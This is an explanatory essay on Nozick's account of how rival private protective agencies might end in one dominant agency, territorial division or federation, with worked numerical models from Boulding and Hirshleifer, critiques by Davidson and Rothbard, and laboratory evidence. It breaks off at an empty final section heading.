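# Territorial division and federation as alternatives to a single dominant protective agency

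## What outcomes did Nozick allow besides one dominant agency?

Where there is no state, rival private organisations that enforce people's rights might settle their relations through territorial division or federation. Nozick (1974) described both in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, along with a better-known outcome in which one organisation defeats the others and becomes something close to a state. Robert Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher who taught at Harvard. In the book he defends the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. The same outcomes now come up in discussions of the states and companies that compete over advanced AI.

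Nozick's opponents were the individualist anarchists, above all the economist Murray Rothbard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that they think even a minimal state violates rights, because it is funded by taxes and suppresses competing protectors. Nozick took this objection seriously and started from a stateless world where most people respect moral limits most of the time. Comparing the state with a war of all against all would prove little, since an anarchist could reply by imagining the worst possible state. But if something like a state would emerge from the best anarchy anyone could reasonably hope for, through steps that wrong no one, then the anarchists' objection in principle fails.

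### From Locke's law of nature to protective agencies

Nozick started from the state of nature, the English philosopher John Locke's term for the condition of people without a common government. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1690) held that people in this state may do as they like without asking anyone's permission, but that a law of nature forbids them to harm one another in life, health, liberty or possessions. Since there are no police, everyone has the right to punish offenders, and the victim also has a right to reparation. Locke admitted that this arrangement is weak because people are bad judges in their own cases.

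Nozick argued that when victims enforce their own rights, they overestimate their injuries and punish too hard. The other side retaliates, and neither can be sure the feud is over, because a promise to stop gives the enemy little assurance. Some victims are also too weak to punish anyone.

An obvious remedy is for people to band together and answer one another's calls for help. But then everyone is permanently on call, a quarrelsome or paranoid member can drag the rest into a fight, and two members may call for help against each other. A group that stayed out of its members' quarrels would probably split, and it would attract aggressors looking for immunity. So the groups that survive adopt some procedure for finding out who is right. They also start to hire specialists, and then businesses called protective agencies appear, selling protection at various prices. An agency investigates, judges,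 punishes and collects compensation for its clients, and it will usually refuse to defend a client who took revenge without its permission.

### One fire and two verdicts

Suppose that Ruth's barn burns down and she accuses her neighbour Tom. Ruth's protective agency, Ash, finds that Tom set the fire, but Tom's agency, Birch, finds that lightning caused it. Ash sends men to collect the price of the barn, and Birch, which owes Tom a defence, sends men to stop them. The barn example is invented, but Nozick discussed this kind of conflict between agencies and thought only three outcomes were worth considering.

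In one outcome, Ash wins this fight and every later one, and Tom has to pay. Birch's other clients notice that their policies protect them against one another but are nearly worthless against Ash's clients, so they switch to Ash. Tom eventually switches too, and the next time a barn burns, a single agency hears both sides. This outcome requires Ash to win always, not just more often than it loses. In a note, Nozick left the reader to work out what happens if agency A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

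Territorial division arises when each agency is stronger in a different area. Ash's power centres on one town and Birch's on another. Each wins the fights close to home, and its advantage shrinks with distance, an idea for which Nozick cited the economist Kenneth Boulding. On the same evidence, Tom pays if the barn is near Ash's town but not if it is near Birch's. People whose agency is weak where they live either move closer to its headquarters or change agencies. After a while few clients of different agencies live side by side, and if Ruth and Tom are still neighbours, they have the same protector. The agencies can still reach different verdicts about a fire that spreads across the border between the two areas. Nozick expected about as much conflict there as at a border between states.

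Ash and Birch form a federation if they win and lose about equally and their clients live among one another and quarrel often. Nozick allowed that the agencies might learn how evenly matched they are from long fighting, from a few skirmishes, or by thinking ahead and not fighting at all. Their managers see that the battles would continue and be expensive, so they agree to send disputed cases to a third judge and abide by the ruling, or they agree on rules about which agency decides which cases. For example, a rule might give every arson case to the agency of the accused, in which case Birch's verdict stands and Tom keeps his money. Lawyers call the existing body of such rules the conflict of laws, and Nozick cited an American restatement of it to show how complicated they can get.

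Ruth and Tom can now stay where they are and keep different agencies. They could not have done so for long if one agency had won or the agencies had divided the territory. Yet Nozick described the result as "one unified federal judicial system", with the agencies as its components.

Retellings tend to oversimplify these outcomes. *The Essential Robert Nozick*, a short introduction from the Fraser Institute, describes the process as a series of mergers that leaves one firm, or one in each distinct area. But Nozick's federated agencies keep operating separately, without the single management and price list of a merged firm. They have to share a way to settle cases on which their verdicts differ.

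### Why protection tends towards monopoly

Dozens of bakers can trade in one city for generations without any of them taking over the market. Libertarian economists generally blame lasting monopolies on governments, but there is no government in the state of nature. So Nozick had to explain why the market for protection would behave differently from the market for bread.

Nozick's answer starts from the fact that the worth of protection is relative. A protection policy is only as good as the agency's ability to prevail over whoever is on the other side, whereas a loaf from a small bakery is just as filling however many people buy from the big one. Relative worth alone would not prevent competitors from operating in the same place. Chess lessons are worth more if the opponent's teacher is worse, but two chess teachers can share a town because they do not break up each other's lessons. Protective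 agencies come into violent conflict because of what they sell, and two of them cannot both provide the strongest protection in the same place.

A numerical example (not Nozick's) shows how the weaker agency then declines. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, anyone is equally likely to quarrel with anyone else, and Ash beats Birch every time. With 500 clients each, a Birch policy is effective in about half of its holder's quarrels, namely those with other Birch clients. That falls to about a fifth when Birch has 200 clients and a tenth when it has 100, while an Ash client has an effective protector throughout. Each departure from Birch therefore removes a larger share of the policy's remaining value for those who stay. The first 100 departures remove a fifth of it, and the fall from 200 clients to 100 removes half. Birch can cut its prices, but it has to pay its guards and judges out of fewer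 fees. Nozick writes that customers will not stably settle for the lesser good, and that the companies selling it are "caught in a declining spiral".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the migration somewhat differently. In its account, a large agency attracts clients because disputes inside one agency are cheaper and easier to resolve than disputes between two. This difference matters for federation. If clients leave Birch because disputes between agencies are slow and expensive, a well-designed treaty removes their reason for leaving, and many agencies could coexist. But a treaty may do little to keep clients who leave because Ash is stronger, if Ash remains stronger under it.

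Nozick's spiral, as he wrote it, explains victory by one agency well. It also explains territorial division, since Birch loses clients on Ash's side of the line and Ash loses clients on Birch's side. It explains federation less well. Nozick presented all three outcomes as following from the relative worth of protection, but when two agencies win equally often, neither is selling worse protection, so the spiral does not start. The agencies turn to a court to avoid the cost of fighting. Federation therefore depends on a balance of strength that the other two outcomes do not require, and if one agency later becomes stronger, its rivals' clients may again have a reason to leave.

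### A conclusion with an "or" in it

Nozick concluded that anarchy gives rise to something very like "a minimal state or a group of geographically distinct minimal states". The group of states results from territorial division. The single state can result from either victory by one agency or federation, because he counted a federal system of agencies as a single agency for this purpose. He later repeated that each territory will have either one dominant agency or several that are federally affiliated "so as to constitute, in essence, one". His term "dominant protective association" covers both. The outcomes can also combine. A country might divide in two, with a single agency north of the border and a federation south of it.

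Nozick wrote "very like" because the association still falls short of a state in two respects. It has not claimed the sole authority to decide who may use force, and it protects only people who pay. He spent much of the next three chapters arguing that it would come to overcome these shortfalls. Suppose that a hermit who has hired nobody decides by tossing a coin that Tom burned the barn, and comes to punish him. Anyone may resist such an unreliable procedure, and Tom's association may do it for him. Everyone has that right, including the hermit, but only the association is strong enough to act on its own judgement against anyone else, so it has a monopoly in fact without any special right to one. It then owes the hermit compensation for leaving him unable to enforce his own rights, and the cheapest way to compensate him is to protect him against its clients. Once it does so, nearly everyone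 in the area has protection, and Nozick was willing to call the association a minimal state.

All this requires someone whom nobody else in the area can overrule. After a territorial division, each agency has that position only inside its own borders. In a federation, only the agencies acting together can have it, since Ash alone cannot overrule Birch.

### A state that nobody plans

Nozick called his account an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith's remark about people who promote an end that was no part of their intention. Such an explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed arose from the actions of people who were not trying to produce it. Money is one of his examples. Barter is awkward, so people accept goods they expect others to want, which makes those goods easier to trade, and a currency appears without anyone agreeing on it. Another is the economist Thomas Schelling's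 model of housing, in which people who merely want 55 per cent of their neighbourhood to be like them produce extreme segregation by moving house. The sorting of Ash's and Birch's clients on either side of a border looks similar.

Nozick wanted this kind of explanation partly for intellectual reasons, because saying that a state arose because people wanted one uses the idea of a state to explain it. He also wanted it because of the dispute with the anarchists. Locke had derived government from a compact, and a compact binds only those who make it. Ruth buys a policy, which she is entitled to do, without making any compact about government. Nobody who sells or buys a policy has "in mind anything so grand" as founding a state.

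The absence of a plan does not justify the result, however. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, stated explicitly that the notion is descriptive and that some patterns that arise this way are undesirable. The justification has to come from the permissibility of each step, which limits how an agency may become dominant. Ash may not forbid people to join Birch merely because Birch might become dangerous. Building up an agency harms nobody unless someone later decides to do wrong, and Nozick held that others may not prohibit an innocent act on the ground that it makes such a decision more likely.

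He also assumed that agencies act in good faith within Locke's law. An openly predatory agency would face boycotts and alliances against it, though he doubted that boycotts would do much. But agencies acting in good faith can still make mistakes. If lightning burned the barn, Ash has taken an innocent man's money by force, though in good faith. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole process can happen without violating anyone's rights.

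Nozick considered whether anarchists who foresaw that protective agencies would lead to a state could prevent it by refusing to join one. He modeled the problem as a game between two people. Each can join an agency and try to keep the other from joining one, or can stay out and leave the other free. If only one joins, that person gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both join, each gets 5. If both stay out, each gets *x*. As long as *x* is below 10, joining is better whatever the other does, since 5 beats 0 and 10 beats *x*. If *x* is 7, both would prefer that neither join, but both join and get 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Defenders of the state often present it as the cure for such dilemmas, but here the state results from one. Nozick warned against taking the numbers too seriously, and he exempted pacifists and others who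 would not hire protection at any price.

Federation is again the hard case, because managers who set up an appeals court are deliberately designing an institution, unlike customers who switch from Birch to Ash or move house. The managers intend to reduce fighting, not to create a state, so the account probably still counts as an invisible-hand one by Nozick's definition. But in the 1994 paper he wondered whether some institutions, such as written constitutions, can be explained this way at all, and a treaty that creates a court and divides up jurisdiction is close to being a written constitution.

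### What the two pages leave open

Nozick described the three outcomes in about two pages and did not explain there what would keep a border in place if one side grew stronger. Locke held that independent rulers remain in a state of nature with one another even when they are allied, because only an agreement to form one political body ends that condition. By this test, two agencies separated by a border are still in a state of nature with each other, although each has ended it within its own territory.

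The test is harder to apply to Ash and Birch once they share a court. They may have become one body, as Nozick thought, or remained two agencies with a treaty. The Stanford entry suggests that the members might compete too much to count as a state.

It is also unclear whether either arrangement would last. According to the Libertarianism.org essay *Anarchy State and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State*, Rothbard believed competing, self-regulating agencies would be stable without a state. Nozick believed clients would desert any agency that regularly lost. Who is right about a given place probably depends on how evenly strength is spread there and on what an agency could gain by ignoring a ruling against it.

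## When would a border between two agencies hold?

A border between Ash and Birch would hold if each agency's strength faded quickly enough with distance to offset the difference in strength between them. Nozick cited a simple model of this from chapter 12 of Boulding's *Conflict and Defense* (1962), which shows when the agencies can divide the territory and when the stronger one takes all of it.

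### Boulding's model

Boulding assumed that each party has a certain strength at its home base and that this strength falls with distance. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* (Adamson and Kimbrough, 2018) restates the model and quotes his summary of it as "the great principle of the further the weaker". A protective agency weakens with distance because its guards have to travel, need supplies sent after them, and know the streets less well when they arrive.

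Let S₁ be Ash's strength at home, S₂ Birch's strength at home, d the distance between their towns, and c the strength that either agency loses per mile. At a place x miles from Ash's town, Ash can bring S₁ − cx to a fight and Birch can bring S₂ − c(d − x). The border lies where these are equal:

x = d/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/(2c)

The first term is the midpoint between the towns. The second term shifts the border away from the stronger agency, and the shift is larger when c is small.

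Suppose two agencies, Ash and Birch, have strengths of 10 and 8 in their home towns, which are six miles apart, and each loses 1 for every mile from home. The border is then four miles from Ash's town and two from Birch's, where each can bring a strength of 6. If Ash pushes a mile further, it has 5 against Birch's 7 and loses, so the border returns to the same place after a raid.

Now suppose someone builds a good road and c falls to 0.2. The formula gives 3 + 5 = 8 miles, which is two miles beyond Birch's town, so there is no border. Ash can reach Birch's headquarters with a strength of 8.8 against Birch's 8 and overrun it without hiring more guards. In general, both agencies can hold their headquarters only if the difference in strength is less than c times d. Here, that requires c to be more than a third.

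The condition depends on the difference in strength, not the ratio, so growth at equal rates favours the stronger agency, even though Ash remains 25 per cent stronger than Birch throughout. With c back at 1, if both double in strength, to 20 and 16, the border moves from 4 miles to 5. If both triple, to 30 and 24, the difference is 6 and Birch loses the last of its territory.

A low c also makes the border more sensitive to changes in strength. One extra unit of strength for Ash moves the border by 1/(2c), which is half a mile when c is 1. When c is 0.4, the border starts at 5.5 miles and the same extra unit moves it 1.25 miles, past Birch's town, so Birch could cease to exist as an agency from one year to the next.

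The two agencies might also lose strength at different rates, for example because only Ash has horses. Birch's survival then depends on how much strength Ash has left when it reaches Birch's town, and so on Ash's rate and not Birch's. Birch's own rate only affects where the border falls. If instead Birch loses 0.2 per mile and Ash loses 1, the border is about 2.7 miles from Ash's town, so the weaker agency holds more than half the ground. Boulding was interested in long-range artillery for a related reason, as Hionis (2015) mentions in *Nonparasitic warlords*. A gun that fires accurately over ten miles reduces how much strength an agency loses with distance, as a good road does.

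Even when the condition fails, Birch may survive because conquering it is not worth the trouble, or because Ash is well behaved. Boulding called a party in this position conditionally viable. For Nozick's purposes, this differs from territorial division, since Birch decides cases in its area only as long as Ash lets it.

### Davidson's strip of land

Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that Nozick had no basis for assuming borders, which in Nozick's account are "merely posited as existing". Davidson pointed out that other theories of the state can easily explain their borders. A state founded by contract covers the area where the signatories lived, and one founded by conquest covers whatever land the conquerors took. But Nozick's state grows out of the sale of protection policies, and selling policies gives an agency no reason to stop at a particular river.

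Davidson had several more specific complaints. Customers near the border can still switch agencies, and the agency that gains them is unlikely to object. Birch could buy a strip of land inside Ash's area and open a branch there, and Nozick could not forbid the sale without violating the owner's rights. Davidson also saw no reason why Ash, if it may stop an unreliable hermit in its own area from punishing people, should tolerate the same behaviour from strangers just outside. Nozick conceded that a hermit with a helicopter could strike from inside the area, but strangers outside could have helicopters too. Davidson thought that Nozick's principles would oblige the agency to keep absorbing its neighbours until it protected the whole earth.

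The complaint about switching seems weak, because Nozick's kind of border can hold even if customers are free to switch. With the original numbers, Ash can bring 7 to a fight three miles from its town and Birch can bring 5. Tom can buy a Birch policy there, but he will then lose his disputes with neighbours who use Ash, so few people will want one. Exactly on the border the two policies are equally good, and people can switch back and forth without moving the line. Some overlap would remain near the border, perhaps a lot if the stronger side usually but not always wins. Nozick could accept this, since he claimed only that there would not be "very much" mixing left.

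The strip of land is a better objection, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose Birch buys a field one mile from Ash's town. Owning the field adds no guards, and Birch can bring only 3 there against Ash's 9. If Birch permanently stations half its strength on the field, it has 4 there against Ash's 9 and only 4 left at home, where Ash can also bring 4. So Nozick can permit the sale and expect it to have little effect.

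Ash's greater strength hardly matters, however, if the people on the strip deal almost entirely with one another, because both sides in most of their disputes are then Birch's clients. A monastery or a company town could probably keep a distant protector for a long time. Nozick's argument about the relative worth of protection applies only to the extent that clients of different agencies quarrel.

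Davidson's own example of an agency for long-haul truckers is harder to fit into a territorial division. Truckers have disputes all along the road, so their agency has no home area where it is strongest. It would have to reach agreements with each local agency or lose most of its fights. It would therefore have a reason to join a federation, and Nozick allowed that territorial division and federation could be combined.

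Nozick's principle of compensation gives him a reasonable reply to the objection that his argument would have Ash absorb the whole earth. Under that principle, Ash owes protection to people whom it prevents from enforcing their rights. It owes Birch's clients nothing, because Birch is strong enough to keep Ash from stopping them. Ash may have the same right to resist an unreliable procedure on either side of the border, but it can exercise that right only on its own side.

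The drawback of this reply is that a border marking only the limit of Ash's power has no moral standing of its own. If Ash grows stronger, it may enforce its verdicts further out, and Nozick has no obvious ground for objecting as long as the verdicts are fair and the procedures reliable. Birch would lose its territory even though no one had attacked it to take territory.

Davidson also seems right that Nozick's conditions for a border come from outside his own argument. The market for protection explains why clients gather around the locally strongest agency, but not why strength should have several centres or fade quickly between them. That depends on facts about towns, roads and weapons, which could easily be different.

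### Why the weaker side stays away

Boulding's model also doesn't explain why Birch gives up all the business two miles from Ash's town, where it is weaker, instead of fighting for a small share. Adamson and Kimbrough fill this gap by letting each side decide, place by place, whether to enter and how hard to fight. In their model, effort costs more farther from home, and entering a place at all has a fixed cost.

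Suppose, for illustration, that a street is worth 100 in fees and each agency's share of the fees equals its share of the total fighting effort. If effort costs both agencies the same, then in the model each gets 50 in fees, spends 25 on fighting and keeps 25. If effort costs Birch three times as much as it costs Ash, Ash gets 75 and keeps about 56 after fighting costs, while Birch gets 25 and keeps about 6.

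If entry is free, Birch will compete for its 6 on this street, and no street belongs entirely to one agency. If entry costs 10, Birch stays off this street, though both agencies still compete on streets near the middle. At a cost of 30, no street can support both, so each agency has its own side to itself. Above 100, neither agency enters.

Exclusive territory therefore needs a substantial cost of entry as well as a cost of distance. Adamson and Kimbrough tested this in the laboratory. Higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more likely, and median behaviour was close to the predictions, even in sessions where they did not tell participants how effort translated into success. The later journal version, *The supply side determinants of territory* (Adamson and Kimbrough 2023), also attributes the extent of territory to the costs of starting and escalating a fight.

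An agency needs guards, judges, a jail and some local knowledge before it can protect its first client on a street, so it will skip streets where it expects to win little business, even if nobody forbids it to enter. This is probably the best answer Nozick could give to Davidson. Nozick listed economies of scale among the pressures that lead out of anarchy, but he did not use them to explain the border between agencies.

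A border that holds can still be expensive. Grossman (2003), in *Fifty-four Forty or Fight!*, distinguishes three outcomes of a territorial dispute: an unfortified border, a peaceful but fortified border, and armed conflict. Nozick's comparison with the border between two states could describe any of them, but clients would care a good deal which one they got, since their fees would pay for the fortifications.

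### When a small advantage wins nearly everything

Boulding's formula treats each side's strength as given. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied contestants who must draw their strength from the resources they are fighting over. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) uses "anarchy" for any situation in which no higher authority regulates how contestants take and protect resources. A book version of the paper (Hirshleifer 2009) offers examples such as gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Hirshleifer stressed that such systems can be orderly and stable.

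His contestants divide their effort between producing things and fighting. A standard formula gives the result of the fighting:

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning, or their shares if they divide the prize. The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter. A side that makes twice its opponent's effort gets twice as much as its opponent when m is 1, and eight times as much when m is 3. Good walls tend to keep decisiveness low, and a weapon that lets the better-armed side finish the fight at once would raise it.

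Decisiveness matters even more if agencies spend what they win in one contest on guards for the next. Suppose Ash has holdings of 10 and Birch has 8, which gives Ash 55.6 per cent of the total. Both always spend the same fraction of their holdings on fighting, and each contest redivides all the holdings according to the formula. The ratio of Ash's holdings to Birch's starts at 1.25, and each contest raises it to the power m.

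| Decisiveness (m) | Ash's share after one contest | Ash's share after four contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 1.5 | 58.3% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 97.3% |

When m is below 1, the weaker agency catches up. At exactly 1, any advantage persists but does not grow. Above 1, even a modest lead grows until there is effectively one agency. The table leaves out any choice about how hard to fight, but it illustrates why Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only when returns to fighting effort diminish strongly. With m above 1, Birch loses holdings in the fighting as well as the clients it loses in Nozick's declining spiral.

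Hirshleifer's other condition is that each contestant's income stays above what it needs to remain viable. An agency that cannot pay its guards will not hold its side of a border for long, even if it and its rival are evenly matched.

The two conditions are connected, because both sides spend more on fighting when it is more decisive. In the standard contest between two equal agencies over a prize worth 100, each spends 25m on fighting, where m measures decisiveness and is at most 2. Each expects half the prize, so it keeps 50 − 25m, which is 37.5 when m is 0.5, 25 when m is 1, and only 10 when m is 1.6. If an agency needs 20 to stay in business, the division fails in the last case even though neither side has an advantage. A poor harvest that shrinks the prize could have the same effect.

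Distance and low decisiveness can each preserve a division. In Boulding's model, fighting is fully decisive, since the stronger side at any given spot wins for certain, but the border holds because each side is stronger at its own end of the road. Hirshleifer's formula doesn't include distance, so the division depends on low decisiveness instead.

But fees from captured territory can undermine a border in Boulding's model too. Suppose each mile of territory adds b to its owner's strength. When Ash advances a mile, it loses c because it is further from home and gains b from the new clients, while Birch gains c and loses b. The border is stable only if b is less than c. With c at 1 and b at 0.5, the border can still be at 4 miles, but an extra unit of strength for Ash now moves it a full mile instead of half a mile. When b reaches 1, no position is stable, and Ash keeps advancing if it has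 any lead.

Anarchy can break down without producing a dominant agency. Hirshleifer thought it could give way to hierarchy or to what he called amorphy, where nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food does not stay in one place long enough to be worth defending. A society whose wealth was equally mobile might have raiders and bodyguards but no agency that controlled territory. Nozick did not include amorphy among the outcomes he thought worth considering, perhaps because he had in mind people with fixed property.

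A hierarchy can also have several rulers. Papazyan (2026) models lineages that compete by accumulating power, which raises their chances in later conflicts over resources. In the model, when a society is large and political competition goes unchecked, a few lineages generally end up with the power and resources. This supports Nozick's expectation that protection would become concentrated, but not his narrower claim that each area would have one dominant agency or a federation, since a few strong agencies without a treaty would be neither.

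### Ash beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar, Cedar beats Ash

So far the agencies have differed only in how strong they are. They might also fight in different ways, so that they can't be ranked by strength. For example, Ash's heavy squads might break Birch's patrols, Birch's patrols might catch Cedar's raiders, and Cedar's raiders might burn Ash's slow supply wagons. Nozick left this case as an exercise, asking the reader to show that each area would still end up with one agency or a federal structure.

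His spiral does not start if the three agencies are equal in size. Suppose, as before, that everyone is equally likely to quarrel with everyone else, and that a policy works against clients of the holder's own agency and clients of the agency it beats. If each agency has a third of the town, every policy works in two thirds of its holder's quarrels, so nobody has a reason to move.

But this balance is fragile. If Ash has 40 per cent of the town and the others have 30 each, the policies of Ash and Cedar work in 70 per cent of quarrels and Birch's in only 60, since Birch loses to the largest agency. Birch's clients start to leave. Suppose they leave until Ash has 50 per cent, Cedar 40 and Birch 10. Cedar's policy now works in 90 per cent of quarrels, because few people are left with the agency that can beat it, while Ash's works in only 60. Clients then start moving to Cedar.

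Once Cedar has most of the town, Birch becomes attractive again, because Birch beats Cedar. If Birch is still in business, it grows at Cedar's expense, and then Ash grows at Birch's. The cycle repeats with larger and larger swings in each agency's share of customers, and no agency keeps the lead.

Bankruptcy could stop this. During a bad stretch, one of the three may have too few clients to pay its guards. If Birch closes first, only Ash and Cedar are left, and Cedar wins. If Ash closes first, Birch wins, and if Cedar closes first, Ash wins. Nozick then gets his single dominant agency, but it dominates because of which agency failed first, not because it was the strongest. If Cedar is the winner, a new firm that copied Birch's methods could beat it from the first day, so Cedar stays dominant only if starting such a firm is slow or expensive.

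A merger could also end the cycle, but only if the partners can't undo it. Ash and Birch together can always send Birch's patrols against Cedar, so the merged firm dominates. But any other pair could do the same to the agency left out. If Ash and Birch agree to split the gains equally, Cedar can offer Birch 60 per cent to change partners. Ash can then offer Cedar half, which is better than the 40 per cent it would have had with Birch. However the three agencies divide the gains, two of them could get more by forming a new pair.

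The managers might foresee this and set up a common court, as Nozick would expect. They have good reason to, since each will probably be on the losing side at some point. But any two members of a federation could still leave together and dominate the third. To stay, they would have to value the savings from peace more than the gains from a temporary partnership, or fear that their partner would be bought off next.

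So Nozick's conclusion does not necessarily follow from the assumptions in his exercise. It follows if entry is costly, if mergers are hard to reverse, or if the agencies care enough about avoiding future fights. These extra conditions are plausible for many places, and a permanent rotation of three agencies would be exhausting for a town. But such a rotation is possible, and it would continue because the worth of protection is relative, as Nozick says.

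### Protective associations in the laboratory

Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tried to see which of Nozick's outcomes people would produce if they had to organise protection themselves. They put 72 George Mason University undergraduates into twelve sessions of six. The participants sat at separate computers, did not know who the others were, and could talk in a public chat room. They were not told that each session would last 40 minutes.

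Each participant started with between 19 and 29 units of a fictitious good, depending on their quiz score. Each unit left in earnings paid a small amount of money every second. Participants could convert units into offence, to take earnings units from someone else, or into defence, to protect their own, but converted units earned nothing. An attack's chance of success was the attacker's offence divided by the sum of the attacker's offence and the target's defence, which is the contest formula with m equal to 1.

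In half the sessions, named after Hobbes, people could talk and attack each other but could not form groups. In the others, named after Nozick, anyone could start a group and invite members. Each group had a private chat room and automatically pooled its members' defence. Members could also choose to pool their offence. They could leave at any time, but the founder could not expel them.

The average participant made $14.50, but would have made $44.35 if nobody had attacked or armed. Efficiency, measured as the share of all units in earnings and averaged over the session, was 27.7 per cent in the Nozick sessions and 35.1 per cent in the Hobbes sessions. Groups therefore did not bring the greater cooperation the experimenters had predicted. The difference was not statistically significant, and with six sessions of each kind, only a large effect would have been detectable. The Hobbes sessions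 alone ranged from 11.6 to 88.2 per cent.

The six Nozick sessions went in quite different directions:

| Session | What happened | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | People refused almost all invitations, and the few late groups were short-lived | 22.7% |
| N2 | Two groups of three fought, then agreed to stop | 34.4% |
| N3 | All six joined one group, kept plundering one another, and split up | 17.6% |
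| N4 | Two groups lasted for much of the session; by the end, four of the five people still active were in one | 26.7% |
| N5 | Two pairs gave way to a group of five, which one person never joined | 13.3% |
| N6 | A well-organised group plundered the rest, then invited them in, and everyone joined | 51.4% |

Sessions N5 and N6 look most like victory by one agency. In N5, the person outside the group kept attacking but could not get through the combined defence of the other five. In N6, the winning group took in the losers by inviting them to join, and by the end everyone had put all their units into earnings. A group's size is not enough to show dominance, since the group in N3 included everyone and did not reduce plunder at all. Nozick's dominant agency has to judge disputes between its own clients, which the N3 group never tried to do.

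N2 comes closest to federation. The two sides were the same size and had been spending heavily on arms. Someone in one group pointed out in the public chat that no one was making money, and someone in the other suggested that they all agree not to attack. Each then persuaded their own group. One of them asked the other side to take its units out of offence as a sign of trust, and the truce held until the end of the session. But the groups did not create a court or any rules about who decides which cases, and the experiment had no disputes about who had damaged whose property for a court to settle.

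Territorial division could not appear because there was no territory. Everybody could attack everybody else equally well, so Boulding's c was zero, and under his condition both sides could survive only if they were equally strong. Two groups nevertheless coexisted for long stretches in N2 and N4, probably in part because fighting was not very decisive. Under the contest formula, one unit of offence beats two units of defence a third of the time, whereas Nozick's first outcome assumes that one side always wins.

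Smith and colleagues concluded that there is no inevitable tendency towards a single group. This describes their sessions accurately, but the experiment's conditions made it hard for Nozick's process to work. Besides the low decisiveness, participants needed an invitation from the winning group's founder before they could defect to it. They also did their own guarding, so there were no customers comparing the policies of rival firms.

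In the chat records, people used the words "they" and "them" an average of about ten times per session in the Nozick sessions and about twice in the Hobbes sessions. In all six Hobbes sessions, but only three of the Nozick sessions, somebody pointed out that everyone would do better by putting their units into earnings. The experimenters suspect that belonging to a group made people think about beating the other group instead of ending the fight. If that is right, evenly matched agencies might take longer to reach a truce than one would expect from Nozick's account of sensible managers.

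Experiments that include geography produce something like borders. Adamson and Kimbrough's work is one example, and *Territory in the State of Nature* reports another, in which people chose the ranges over which they would compete for resources. When resources were evenly spread, the ranges of equally strong players overlapped less than the underlying model predicted. When resources were concentrated, weaker players instead more often chose ranges inside a stronger player's.

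## Is a federation with one appeals court really a single agency?

Agencies whose clients live on the same streets can't divide cases by territory, so they need some way to settle the cases on which they disagree. Nozick thought that once agencies like Ash and Birch had such a procedure, they would be a single agency for most purposes. His anarchist critics think they would still be two firms with a contract. The dispute arises partly because Nozick used the word "federal" for arrangements in which the agencies share very different amounts of authority.

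### How two agencies become one system

Nozick's argument for counting a federation as one agency is short. It goes roughly like this:

1. Two agencies that win about equally often agree to accept a third judge's ruling, or fixed rules, whenever their verdicts differ.
2. Nearly everyone in the area then lives under a common system that judges between their claims and enforces their rights.
3. This system can do what a victorious agency could do. It can stop anyone else in the area from using a procedure it thinks unreliable, and nobody can stop it.
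4. So the system as a whole is the dominant protective association, and what Nozick later argues about that association applies to a federation too.

Nozick says little to defend the third step. No member of a federation can overrule the others, so the members would first have to agree on which procedures to forbid.

The second step depends on what "common system" means. In *Market Anarchism as Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Roderick Long accused Locke of confusing having a judge for every dispute with having one judge for all disputes, and Nozick may make the same mistake. Everyone may like some television show without all liking the same one. Similarly, a judge may settle each dispute between an Ash client and a Birch client without the same judge settling them all. Nozick mentions both a shared court and rules about which agency decides, but only the court is clearly a single judge.

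### A shared court or a set of rules

With a shared court, Ash and Birch investigate as before and go to court only if their verdicts differ, which may be rare. If each agency serves half the town and clients quarrel at random, half of all quarrels are between an Ash client and a Birch client. If the agencies reach the same verdict in nine out of ten of these, the court hears 5 per cent of the town's quarrels. The court would influence more quarrels than it hears, since each agency would try to guess what it would decide, but the agencies would still judge most quarrels themselves.

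The other arrangement relies on conflict-of-laws rules instead of a shared judge. When a case involves two legal systems, these rules determine which court may hear it, whose law that court should apply, and whether the other system must honour the ruling.

Suppose Tom sells Ruth a horse and tells her it is sound, and a week later it goes lame. Ash's law makes a seller refund the price of an unsound horse. Birch's law leaves the loss with the buyer unless the seller lied. Ash and Birch operate on the same streets, so they cannot decide which law applies by asking where the parties made the sale, which is a traditional approach between countries. They need rules that depend on who the parties are.

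Such rules have a precedent in the tribes Rothbard mentions in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (republished by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*). These tribes shared the same areas after the fall of Rome. Each tribesman came under his own tribe's law, and the tribes had agreed ways of settling disputes between them.

Suppose the agencies agree that the buyer's agency decides disputes over sales and the agency of the accused decides wrongs such as arson and fraud. Ruth presents her complaint as a dispute over a sale, so Ash hears it and orders a refund. Tom replies that she is accusing him of lying about the horse, which is fraud, so Birch hears the case too. It finds that Tom believed the horse was sound and clears him. Both agencies have followed the rules and still disagree, as they did about the barn.

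The agencies could let the complainant label the case, but then Ruth would call every fraud a sale. They could write more detailed rules, or appoint someone to decide which label fits. That person would be a shared judge with a very narrow job. The rules also have to set the date that determines which agency a person belongs to. Otherwise Tom could wait until the horse goes lame and then join whichever agency's law suits him.

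So rules of jurisdiction probably tend to grow into something like a court, which supports Nozick's argument. But the rules alone don't make the agencies one system in any strong sense. Courts in Japan and Brazil also use conflict-of-laws rules, but the two countries aren't one state. The restatement that Nozick cited dealt mainly with the American states, which already shared a constitution and a supreme court. This may have made the rules look more unifying than they are.

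### Objections from the market

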